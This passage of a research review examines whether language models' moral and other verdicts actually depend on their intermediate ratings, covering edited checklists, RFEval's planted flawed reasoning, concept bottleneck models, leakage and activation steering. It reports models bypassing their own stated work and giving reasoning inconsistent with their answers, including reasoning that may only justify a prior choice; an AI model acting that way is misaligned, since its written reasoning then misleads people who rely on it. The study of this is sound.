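The evidence is mixed across tasks. The gap in grading looks most like a failure of arithmetic. Few models could grade well with or without the checklist, and the gap was only 6 to 13 points for the three largest models, which presumably count better. On code, the gap grew with size among the Qwen models, from 13 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 42 for the 32-billion one and 58 for the 235-billion one. In one example program, the last step doubles a variable y, and the edit changes y from 4 to 7. A model that can follow whole programs can surely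 double 7, so if it still answers 8, it has probably worked from the code instead of the trace.

Models also seem to bypass the checklist in fact-checking, because they could judge the claims without it. Eleven models averaged 82% accuracy when they judged claims directly and 61% when they filled in the checklist first. But the prompt doesn't include a rule for how the yes-or-no answers determine the verdict. If one of the five answers changes, a model might reasonably still judge the claim to be supported, and the test would count this as a failure.

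The tester could separate the two faults with a control that shows the model the edited checklist without the essay. If the model counts correctly there but gives the old grade when the essay is present, the essay is causing it to depart from the checklist. The same control would work for the carer, with the model given four numbers, the weights and the threshold, but no story.

The tool improved faithfulness but lowered accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on table reading and from 40% to 30% on code, and hardly changed on grading. Some of the loss may come from badly written commands. But the tool also prevents a model from bypassing a mistake in its own work to reach the right answer.

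### Instructions and training

A model might ignore an edited rating because it has no instruction to give the ratings priority over the story. Somov and colleagues tested two versions of such an instruction. The stronger one told the model to treat its intermediate work as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. It raised the average F_Strong over the 12 models from 0.46 to 0.48 on grading and from 0.46 to 0.51 on fact-checking.

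Results on fact-checking varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while Qwen-3 8B fell from 0.31 to 0.21. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but its accuracy also fell to zero. Even guessing would get some two-answer questions right, so the model had probably stopped answering in a usable form.

The researchers also trained two models on pairs of replies to edited work, where the preferred reply followed the edit and the other kept the original answer. On grading, this raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.73 for Qwen-3 8B, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1 8B. Both models improved on code.

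On fact-checking, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and made it more self-consistent (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but F_Strong fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. Someone who checked only whether verdicts matched checklists would have concluded that the training had worked.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained models differently, on arithmetic and commonsense questions. They replaced a step in a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely its original answer became. They then fine-tuned the model on continuations in which the replacement had affected the answer. Replacing a step typically made Qwen3-8B's original answer to a school maths problem 1.8 times less likely before training and 3.8 times less likely afterwards. On the commonsense questions, the factor rose from about 1.1 to 1.6.

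Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, although their table shows Mistral-7B falling from 50% to 41% on the maths problems. Their measure is easier to satisfy than F_Strong. A model can score well on it by losing confidence when a step becomes nonsense, whereas a person who corrects a rating needs the verdict to change to match the correction.

### Models that reason at length

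Somov and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, in which a model writes a long private analysis before replying. A longer analysis gives a model more room both to work through its ratings and to produce reasons for disregarding them.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 questions, none specifically about morality. For each question, they had another model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's private reasoning, as if the model had written it, and compared the model's output with what it normally produced.

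The researchers counted an output as faithful if it met two conditions. First, the reasoning and the answer had to support the same position, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explained why it was changing position. Second, the inserted argument had to change the position of either the reasoning or the answer. They scored only cases in which the argument opposed the model's original position.

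By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The most common fault was inconsistency after the insertion. A model might continue from the flawed argument and then give the correct answer without mentioning any error, so a reader would think the analysis supported a different answer.

The second condition is questionable because a model that points out the planted error and keeps its original answer counts as unfaithful, simply because its answer hasn't changed. Spotting the error and not being swayed by it is good reasoning, and a fair test would credit it. The effect on the total is probably modest, since failures of the second condition were much less common than inconsistency.

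Larger models were not always more faithful. Qwen3-32B scored 73%, compared with 42% for its 8-billion-parameter relative, but gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%, below the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 32%. Han and colleagues could compare differently trained versions of the same model in two families. Supervised training on written examples roughly preserved faithfulness, but adding reinforcement learning lowered it from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct final answers, which gives a model little incentive to keep its reasoning consistent with them.

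Developers of the most capable closed models often prevent outsiders from editing the private analysis. To get round this, the researchers supplied the argument in a conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had written. The results for open models therefore may not apply to the leading closed ones.

### Moral cases without an agreed rule

Everyone can agree that seven true items make a 7 in a chemistry grade, but there is no comparable rule for weighing a carer's malice against the small sum she took. If a model still condemns her after its rating of her intent is edited, it may be ignoring that rating, or it may give harm and vulnerability enough weight to condemn her anyway.

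One solution is to state the weights and threshold in the prompt, which turns the moral case into a task with a known rule. Another is to ask for a wrongness score instead of a word and test only whether the score moves in the right direction. A tester could set intent to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 in turn. Whatever the weights are, the score should fall or stay level at each step, provided that everyone accepts that worse intentions don't make an act less wrong. A score that never moves would suggest that the intent rating doesn't affect the verdict.

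In moral cases, a model seems likely to bypass its ratings because it can judge the story directly. Fact-checking and code offered a similar shortcut and had the largest gaps. Models also tend to react to the worst fact in a moral story, as those tested by Machidon and colleagues did with the driver of the stolen car. Such a model may still condemn the carer after an edit indicates that she meant no harm.

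Han and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the opposite. Faithfulness averaged 70% on legal questions, compared with 28% on maths and 24% on code. The researchers suggest that a model has to repair a flawed step in maths before it can finish, and often does so silently, whereas a legal question allows several defensible lines of argument. Moral questions are more like legal ones in this respect. *MoReBench* also reports that replacing a model's reasoning with an expert's case for the opposite action, in a test on 30 dilemmas, could change the action the model chose. But a whole argument for an action is much harder to overlook than one altered number, and it specifies which conclusion to reach.

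An edited rating can also contradict the story. If the story states that the carer knew whose purse it was and planned the theft for a week, an intent rating of 1 is false, and a model that disregards it may be judging well. A fair test of whether the verdict depends on the rating should use a story that leaves the rated feature unclear. For example, the story might report only that the carer took the purse from a shared table and later spent the money. Intent ratings of 2 and 8 would then both be reasonable, and the model would have no good reason to overrule either.

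### Edited appraisals and predicted emotions

Research on emotion offers a way to test, without a formula, whether a verdict depends on the ratings. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from the people who had lived through them. The writers explained how they had appraised the event, for example whether they had felt in control and who they thought was responsible. They then rated it on 22 appraisal statements and reported their emotions. For half of the accounts, five other people read the story and answered the same questions on the writer's behalf.

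The writer and a reader sometimes gave opposite ratings of whether the situation was under control. In those cases, the researchers gave a model the story with the writer's explanation, and then the same story with the reader's. They compared the change in the model's predictions with the difference between the two people's answers, rather than with a rule, to see whether the direction and size corresponded.

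Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B adjusted their appraisal ratings in line with the human differences on most dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, did so more weakly. EmoLLaMa, a model trained to analyse emotion, hardly adjusted its ratings.

Predicting emotions well did not guarantee that a model used the appraisals. Llama 3.1 8B identified negative emotions slightly better than the human readers did, with an F1 of 0.60 against their 0.56. Yet swapping the explanations affected its choice of negative emotions noticeably less than it affected the choices of three other models. Llama may have learned which emotions usually go with which events, so that it predicts sadness for a funeral however the person appraised it. Similarly, a model could reliably condemn theft but give the same verdict whatever the thief intended.

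Relying on an intermediate step can also make predictions worse, as it did for most of the models' predictions when they were given appraisal explanations they had written themselves. GPT-5.2's F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.10 and Claude's by about 0.06. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations often used exaggerated emotional language, which may have distorted the later predictions. By contrast, the writers' own numerical ratings helped most models predict how intense the emotions were. A rating step therefore improves predictions only if the ratings are good enough.

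*CAREBench* is closer to moral judgment than chemistry grading is, but the swap was less precise than editing one number. A reader's explanation of why the writer lacked control might also reveal how frightened the reader thought the writer was. The explanations were also part of the user's description of the event. A model may rely on such information more than on an altered rating in its own reply, particularly if the rating seems to conflict with the story.

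### Responsible patients and random kidneys

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied how models decide which of two patients should get a kidney, a moral decision that people base partly on responsibility. Patient A has no history of harming their own health, while Patient B has, for example, drunk heavily. The researchers gave 12 models questions from an earlier study of people. They tested some models both with and without reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations.

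Models and people gave almost the same average rating for responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But when they had to allocate the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, compared with 24.7% of responses from models without reasoning mode and 9.4% from models with it. Most models chose to allocate it at random.

The models' ratings may still affect their verdicts here, but with different weights from the ones people use. The models also rated how unfair it would be to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, and averaged 5.6 out of 7, whereas people averaged 3.9. A model that rates Patient B as highly responsible, but objects even more strongly to using that responsibility, would naturally choose a random draw. When models gave a high responsibility rating and still chose a random draw, most of their written responses acknowledged the responsibility and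 then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Anyone who assumed that models combine the ratings as people typically do would wrongly conclude that such a model had contradicted its own ratings.

The written reasoning can't show what caused the choice, since a model may have chosen a random draw first and found the fairness argument afterwards. The ratings can't show it either, because in the scenarios with a choice to make, the models allocated the kidney before answering the questions about responsibility and unfairness. They also mostly chose a random draw when asked only the allocation question. The study therefore compares two kinds of judgment and doesn't test whether rating first would change the decision.

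Changing the facts did affect both the ratings and the verdicts. Models rated Patient B much less responsible when the patient had no way of learning about the health risk. Among models without reasoning mode, the share choosing Patient A fell from 37.4% when the patient knew the risk to 12.6% when the patient could not have known. So responsibility probably has some effect on these models' decisions. But Hosseini and colleagues changed the story rather than the rating, so the new facts could have affected a model's rating and verdict separately, without the verdict depending on the rating.

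In a version about hip surgery, some models seemed to respond to something outside the responsibility ratings. Smoking made recovery harder but didn't cause the patient's condition, and models rated the smoker much less responsible for the illness than in the kidney version. If that responsibility had driven the decision, they should have chosen Patient A, the non-smoker, less often. Instead they chose Patient A slightly more often, in 23% of responses compared with 16% for kidneys. The increase came from a few models and was not significant overall, but one of them, Claude Haiku without reasoning mode, went from always deciding at random to choosing Patient A 85% of the time. A plausible reason is that the non-smoker would benefit more from the operation, which none of the responsibility questions covered.

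To separate these explanations, a tester could have the model rate responsibility and unfairness in the kidney case before allocating the kidney, then edit one rating at a time. Suppose the model gives the kidney to Patient A when the unfairness rating is cut from 6 to 1, but goes back to a random draw when responsibility is cut as well. The decision would then depend on both ratings, as the models' written reasoning suggests. If the model chose at random after every edit, its stated concern for fairness would look more like a justification for the decision than its cause.

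## Networks built so that verdicts must pass through named features

In a *concept bottleneck model*, the part of the network that gives the verdict receives only the predicted features, which researchers in this field call concepts. They have tested these networks mostly on images and medical tasks. One of the few tests close to moral judgment concerns hate speech.

### Training the two halves

Each training case needs human ratings of every feature (c) and a human verdict (y). For moral cases, people would have to rate harm, intent, vulnerability and unfairness in thousands of stories and also judge each act. From these labels the network learns g (the *concept predictor*), which predicts the ratings from the case, and f (the *label predictor*), which predicts the verdict from the ratings. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to hold the ratings, with one unit per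 feature.

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures the network's errors. If L_C is the loss for ratings and L_Y the loss for verdicts, there are three ways to train the halves:

| Training | g minimises | f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum |

With independent training, f is trained on human ratings but receives g's imperfect ratings in use. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's usual errors. Joint training also lets g adapt to f, and λ sets the weight of accurate ratings relative to accurate verdicts. If λ is small, training can distort the ratings whenever that improves the verdicts.

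Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks in 2020. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Network | X-rays: root mean square error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
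| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not lower accuracy on x-rays, where radiologists use the same features to set the grade, but it lowered accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points.

The researchers then simulated an expert who corrects the network's ratings. Correcting just two features reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent network did best when they corrected all ten, presumably because its f had trained on true ratings. But a joint network with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when they corrected its ratings. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, although both were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which may also limit the benefit of corrections in moral systems, where a weighted sum is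 the obvious choice for f.

A bottleneck can also make a network less sensitive to irrelevant context. In one test, researchers trained networks on images in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck networks. A moral bottleneck might similarly make a model less sensitive to irrelevant details in a prompt, provided that those details don't affect the ratings.

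Learning through features can need less data too. On x-rays, the sequential network matched the ordinary one with about a quarter of the training cases. For a simplified linear model with unlimited data, Koh and colleagues proved that

(excess error with bottleneck) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of features, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the ratings and the verdicts. With few features and equal noise, the bound is about a half. If the ratings are three times as noisy as the verdicts, it rises to about three quarters. Moral ratings may well be noisy, since even trained annotators often disagree about appraisals. The proof also assumes that the verdict depends on the case only through the listed features, which is unlikely with a short moral list.

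### Versions for text

Human ratings of every feature are expensive, so versions of these networks for text usually get the ratings from a language model. Text Bottleneck Models have GPT-4 infer the features. CB-LLM has ChatGPT propose the features, then uses a separate model to turn texts and features into lists of numbers, which are similar when a text and a feature fit each other. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) describe both systems and object that their features have no standard form, mixing topics such as "personal threats" with styles such as irony.

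Their own system, SCBM, uses adjectives that social scientists chose for describing hate speech and replies to it. For each adjective, SCBM prompts Llama to say whether the word describes the text. It adds up the probabilities of the different forms of "yes" as the first word and uses the total, rather than the written answer, as a repeatable score between 0 and 1. A small classifier with about 76,000 adjustable parameters then weights the scores and picks a label without receiving the text.

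The researchers tested SCBM on five datasets, with labels such as "offensive" or "counter speech". The table gives the F1 score averaged over the labels, first for all five datasets and then for one whose labels are kinds of counter speech, such as humour, facts or accusations of hypocrisy.

| Method | All five datasets | Kind of counter speech |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, direct answer | 0.42 | 0.20 |
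| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, with five labelled examples | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| SCBM, with Llama 3.1's adjective scores | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, trained on each dataset | 0.71 | 0.75 |

SCBM's classifier learned from thousands of human labels and Llama's direct answers used none, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.69 doesn't show that the adjectives improved Llama's judgments. XLM-RoBERTa, an ordinary text network trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. SCBM scored about three points lower than XLM-RoBERTa on average and 12 points lower on kinds of counter speech, so the adjectives probably missed something in the text that mattered for that task.

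Some of the adjectives also mean nearly the same thing as the verdict. For a sample of offensive posts, the highest-scoring adjectives included "derogatory", "degrading" and "slanderous". A classifier that calls a post offensive because Llama finds it derogatory does depend on Llama's ratings, but those ratings explain little. A moral bottleneck with a feature called "cruelty" would have the same weakness.

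### How a score can carry the verdict

Leakage, or extra information about the answer hidden in a feature's score, can be hard to notice. Suppose a network has only one feature, harm, which people rate from 0 to 1. In 100 training stories, somebody suffers moderate harm, which people always rate 0.65. In half of these stories the act is wrong, as when a man hurts a child out of spite. In the other half it is not, as when a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Another 100 stories contain little harm, rated 0.10, and no wrongdoing.

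An accurate harm rating can't distinguish the father from the spiteful man. A jointly trained network can still separate them by scoring the father 0.62 and the spiteful man 0.68, while f learns to answer "wrong" above 0.65. Anyone who inspects the scores will see two moderate harms, both rated with almost no error, even though the small difference between them determines the verdict.

Joint training rewards this trick. If the rating loss is the squared error, a shift of 0.03 costs 0.03² = 0.0009. Without the shift, f can only guess on the moderate-harm stories, which costs ln 2, or about 0.69, under the usual loss for yes-or-no answers. With it, that cost can fall almost to zero. The network therefore gains by leaking unless λ is above roughly

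0.69 / 0.0009 ≈ 770

Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds.

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the human ratings, ĉ for the network's scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the verdict in bits. In the example, human ratings leave one full bit of uncertainty about half the stories and none about the rest, so H(y | c) is 0.5. Adding the network's scores removes all of it. The leakage is 0.5 bits, whereas an honest score of 0.65 for every moderate harm would leak nothing.

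To estimate this on real data, a tester trains one classifier to predict verdicts from the human ratings and another to predict them from both the ratings and the scores, then compares the uncertainty left in their predictions. Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. The estimate nearly always fell when the true leakage fell, but some of the noisier runs gave negative values, which are impossible in theory. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the network's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true features. Here that is 100% minus 75%, or 25 points.

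Both measures treat the human ratings as a complete and accurate description of the feature. If people can only answer "harm" or "no harm", a network that outputs accurate degrees of harm will predict verdicts better than their answers do, and the difference will count as leakage. Moral features come in degrees, so a tester needs fine-grained human ratings, preferably averaged over several people.

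Correcting a leaky score can make the verdict worse. Suppose an editor changes the father's score from 0.62 to the human value, 0.65. The new rating is more accurate, but it removes the signal that separated him from the spiteful man and leaves f at its threshold, where its verdict is no better than chance. If the editor thinks the spines hurt a good deal and enters 0.70, the verdict goes against him. Koh and colleagues' joint network with the low λ probably failed in a similar way, since its scores matched the true features less closely than the other networks' scores did.

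Independent training stops f from learning such a code, because f is never trained on the network's own scores. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the second decimal place, though Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that some leakage still remains.

### Whether an incomplete list needs leakage

In the example, the network leaked because its list of features was too short. A rating for justification would have explicitly distinguished the father from the spiteful man. Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody can supply the missing features.

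In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) try to remove leakage. If a score labelled "harm" also carries other information, an explanation in terms of harm is false, and corrections may backfire. During training, they penalise the network whenever a score is more or less informative about the answer than the true feature would be. They report that the network leaks much less and is still as accurate as an ordinary one.

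However, their main example was an easy one for the strict view. The task was to sort news articles into categories, and they had asked Claude for features that distinguish those categories. Even before they added the penalty, the bottleneck network was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% without a bottleneck, so the listed features left out little information that the task needed.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) takes the opposite position in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that real feature lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a network that can use only the listed features will be too inaccurate to be useful. He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the named features leave out, and if the information about each named feature stays in the part of the network that a correction changes.

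To encourage this, he adds a loss for wrong answers after every named feature has its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x), with all named features set to c), y)

He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A strict, independently trained network identified 47.6% of the birds. A network with the same 22 attributes plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and it rated the attributes almost as well as the strict one. Correcting attributes in this kind of network hardly helped unless it was trained with the new loss, in which case corrections improved accuracy further.

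Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five bottleneck values with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and strict networks shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict networks did. He asks why anyone should call the strict network interpretable but not the leaky one. But 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and if the unnamed values raise accuracy by 26 points, they must determine many of the answers.

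He also says that a strict network with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong for a network whose f uses only honest ratings. Its verdict on the father may be mistaken, but the ratings and the rule fully explain it.

The list of four moral features is surely incomplete. It omits, for example, consent, justification, promises and special duties. A strict network might therefore still condemn the carer whom the patient had sent for groceries. On the strict view, the designer should accept such mistakes for now, refer doubtful cases to a person, and add a rating for consent. On Espinosa Zarlenga's view, the designer should let an unnamed channel carry the fact that the carer had permission, and train the network so that correcting the ratings for intent or harm still works.

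The unnamed channel would probably make verdicts match people's more often, but it would also let in things that nobody wants to count, such as the user's role or a stranger's ethnicity. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that learning such shortcuts is a legitimate concern but considers it a problem of neural networks in general. The problem is more serious in moral judgment than in bird identification, where a photographer only needs the right species, because a person whom a system condemns can reasonably ask which facts counted against them.

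Extending the list also recovers accuracy. With all 112 attributes, Koh and colleagues' independent network identified 76% of the birds, slightly more than the leaky network did with 22, though the two studies' networks may differ in other ways. For moral cases, extending the list therefore seems better than allowing leaks, as long as designers can still name what is missing, but it gives people more features to check.

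There are also compromises. Kalampalikis and colleagues let the designer choose which features may affect which answers, and add an unnamed channel that training discourages the network from relying on. With such a design, a moral system could let the outcome affect blame but not wrongness. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead make the unnamed values respond to corrections. For one feature and one unnamed value r, the update is

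new r = old r + (covariance of r and the feature / variance of the feature) × (corrected score − predicted score)

If that ratio is 0.6 and an editor lowers the intent score by 2, r falls by 1.2. This removes some of the suspicion that usually goes with bad intent. But the size of the change comes from patterns the network has learned, which may not fit the case the editor is looking at.

### Correcting some ratings and not others

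A reviewer will rarely check every rating behind a verdict. Correcting only some of them can make the verdict worse even without leakage, because two errors may have been cancelling each other out. In the carer example, the true ratings are 4 for harm and 9 for intent. Suppose a model overrates harm and underrates intent, while the other two ratings, the weights and the threshold of 5 stay the same.

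| State of the ratings | Harm | Intent | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 8 | 3 | 6.1 | wrong |
| Harm corrected | 4 | 3 | 4.9 | not wrong |
| Both corrected | 4 | 9 | 6.7 | wrong |

An editor who fixes the harm rating and stops there turns a correct verdict into an incorrect one.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study whether this happens on average as well as in single unlucky cases. For a set S of corrected features, they define harm as

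η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average loss after correcting the features in S, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made the network worse overall.

The researchers include Espinosa Zarlenga, and their first result limits his earlier claim. They prove that his two conditions for benign leakage can hold arbitrarily closely while corrections still do arbitrarily large harm. The conditions cover what information the network stores and where, but not how f's output changes when an editor changes a score and leaves the unnamed values alone. That combination may never have appeared in training.

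They then trained networks on birds with 80 different lists of 50 attributes, and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 attributes helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the network did worse at some stage than with no corrections. Corrections did harm more often when the list left out more of what mattered.

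The researchers added another loss, which penalises the network whenever correcting one more feature makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Accuracy hardly changed, at about 78%. Even without the new loss, the harms were small, with the worst stage raising the average loss by 0.0054. The high percentages therefore overstate the problem for these birds. The orders were also random, whereas a person would probably start with the rating that looked most obviously wrong.

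### Whether the features help people decide

In these simulations, a perfectly informed editor supplies every correction. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In their study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the network got eight right. Some participants had no help, and some saw only the network's answer. Others also saw its verdicts on six features, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a sparrow, and a final group could edit those verdicts and watch the answer change.

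| Help from the network | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the features along with the network's answer helped them little more than showing the answer alone, and none of the differences between the three kinds of help was statistically significant overall. But the features did help people resist some of the network's mistakes. When the network misjudged an email, people who could see its features but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

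About a third of those who could edit the features never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who edited may have been more careful, although excluding the non-editors made no difference on emails. People edited wrong features more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged, editing only 22% of them on emails and 33% on sparrows.

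Bogani and colleagues conclude that these networks help most when people find the task difficult and the features are easy to verify. Moral judgment often meets neither condition, because people tend to be confident about what is wrong, and "unfairness", like "time pressure", is harder to verify than a striped chest. The study also scored people against known answers, which moral cases lack, and it did not test whether a bottleneck helps two people see which feature they disagree about.

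### A language model with 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a bottleneck language model that writes free text. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 33,732 medical concepts that a user can turn up or down, and tests whether adjusting these concepts could correct dangerous mistakes. The model read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and advised what to do. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide, and the model detected 51 of the hazards.

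For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard. They also tried three ways of changing the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model that had detected 65 of the 144 hazards. One strengthened features found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many simpler parts. The other two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", added the average difference between the model's activity on hazards it had detected and on hazards it had missed.

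| Change | Missed hazards now recognised | Recognised hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
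| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases a physician wrote. Changing the relevant concepts did more harm than good and worked no better than changing random ones. The "best setting" turned the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model less likely to detect danger.

Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01 and hardly differed between recognised and missed hazards. They infer that the concepts contribute very little to what the model writes. If so, most of the information bypasses Steerling's layer of named concepts. The name "concept bottleneck" therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, and a buyer would need to check that changing a concept changes the output in the right direction.

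Steerling was a poor subject for this test, though, because it could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of hazardous cases and 30% of harmless ones. Editing concepts can't easily correct a judgment the model hardly makes, so a more competent bottleneck model might respond better to such edits.

Basu and colleagues report that a simple classifier applied to Qwen's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, while Qwen's written answers caught only 45% of the hazards. They call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but AUC and detection rate measure different things. A less rigid method of reading Qwen's answers also raised the detection rate to 73%.

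The classifier may also have had an easier task. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a classifier that identified only whether a physician wrote the case would have an AUC of about 0.83.

The separator vector did best, with 15 more hazards recognised overall, though it left 76% of the missed ones uncorrected. That figure of 15 may be too optimistic, because the researchers tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. They also ran out of computing time before they could try a random direction at strength 10.

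## Changing moral features inside an ordinary network

Researchers can look for a feature in an ordinary language model's internal activity and change it there, even though the model has no layer of named features like the one in Steerling-8B. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, for every word or part of a word. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, each hidden state contains 2,048 numbers. A feature such as intent may correspond to a *direction*, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers.

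### Finding a direction and adding it

One way to find a direction is to subtract averages. For intent, a researcher could average the hidden states for stories about deliberate harm, do the same for stories about accidents, and take the difference as the direction v. Another way is to train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts people's ratings from the hidden state:

rating = w·h + b

w·h means multiplying each number in the hidden state h by the matching number in w and adding the results. The trained w serves as the direction.

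*Activation steering* adds a multiple of the direction while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The remaining layers carry on from h′ instead of h.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for deliberate harms and (1, 3) for accidents. The direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). If the carer's hidden state is (4, 6), steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (2, 6), and a probe for intent will give a lower reading. But if the later layers compute the verdict from the second number alone, the verdict against her will not change.

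A probe may be able to read a feature from a model's hidden state even if that feature doesn't affect the verdict. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a Llama 3.1 model to sort sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. At the best layer, the probe was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The hidden state therefore contains information about the foundations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

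### Appraisals and emotions

The closest test of whether appraisals cause a model's answers concerns emotions rather than moral verdicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 short accounts of real events, whose writers had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on a list of appraisals from 1 to 5. For example, the person who wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride, and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which somebody else caused it. Ten models read the accounts and chose among 13 emotion words. For each model, the researchers analysed only the accounts where it chose the writer's own word, which left at least 2,700.

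The researchers first looked for the layers that determine the emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the emotion levelled off at layer 10. The model's attention units bring in information from earlier words. When the researchers copied these units' output from a run on one story into a run on another, the first story's emotion often transferred too, but only around layers 9 to 11. The other models showed a similar pattern in their middle layers.

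The researchers then steered appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B alone. They trained a probe for each appraisal and removed from its direction v whatever the other appraisals' directions could account for:

z = (I − P)v

P gives the part of v that the other directions can reproduce, and I is the identity, so z is v with that part removed. Adding z changes the probe reading for one appraisal and leaves the readings for the others unchanged. The table shows the results for the middle layers.

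| Change to the hidden state | Emotions that became more common |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness raised | joy, pride |
| Pleasantness lowered | sadness, guilt, anger |
| Other-agency raised | anger |
| Other-agency lowered | guilt |
| Pleasantness raised, other-agency raised | joy |
| Pleasantness raised, other-agency lowered | pride, with no joy |
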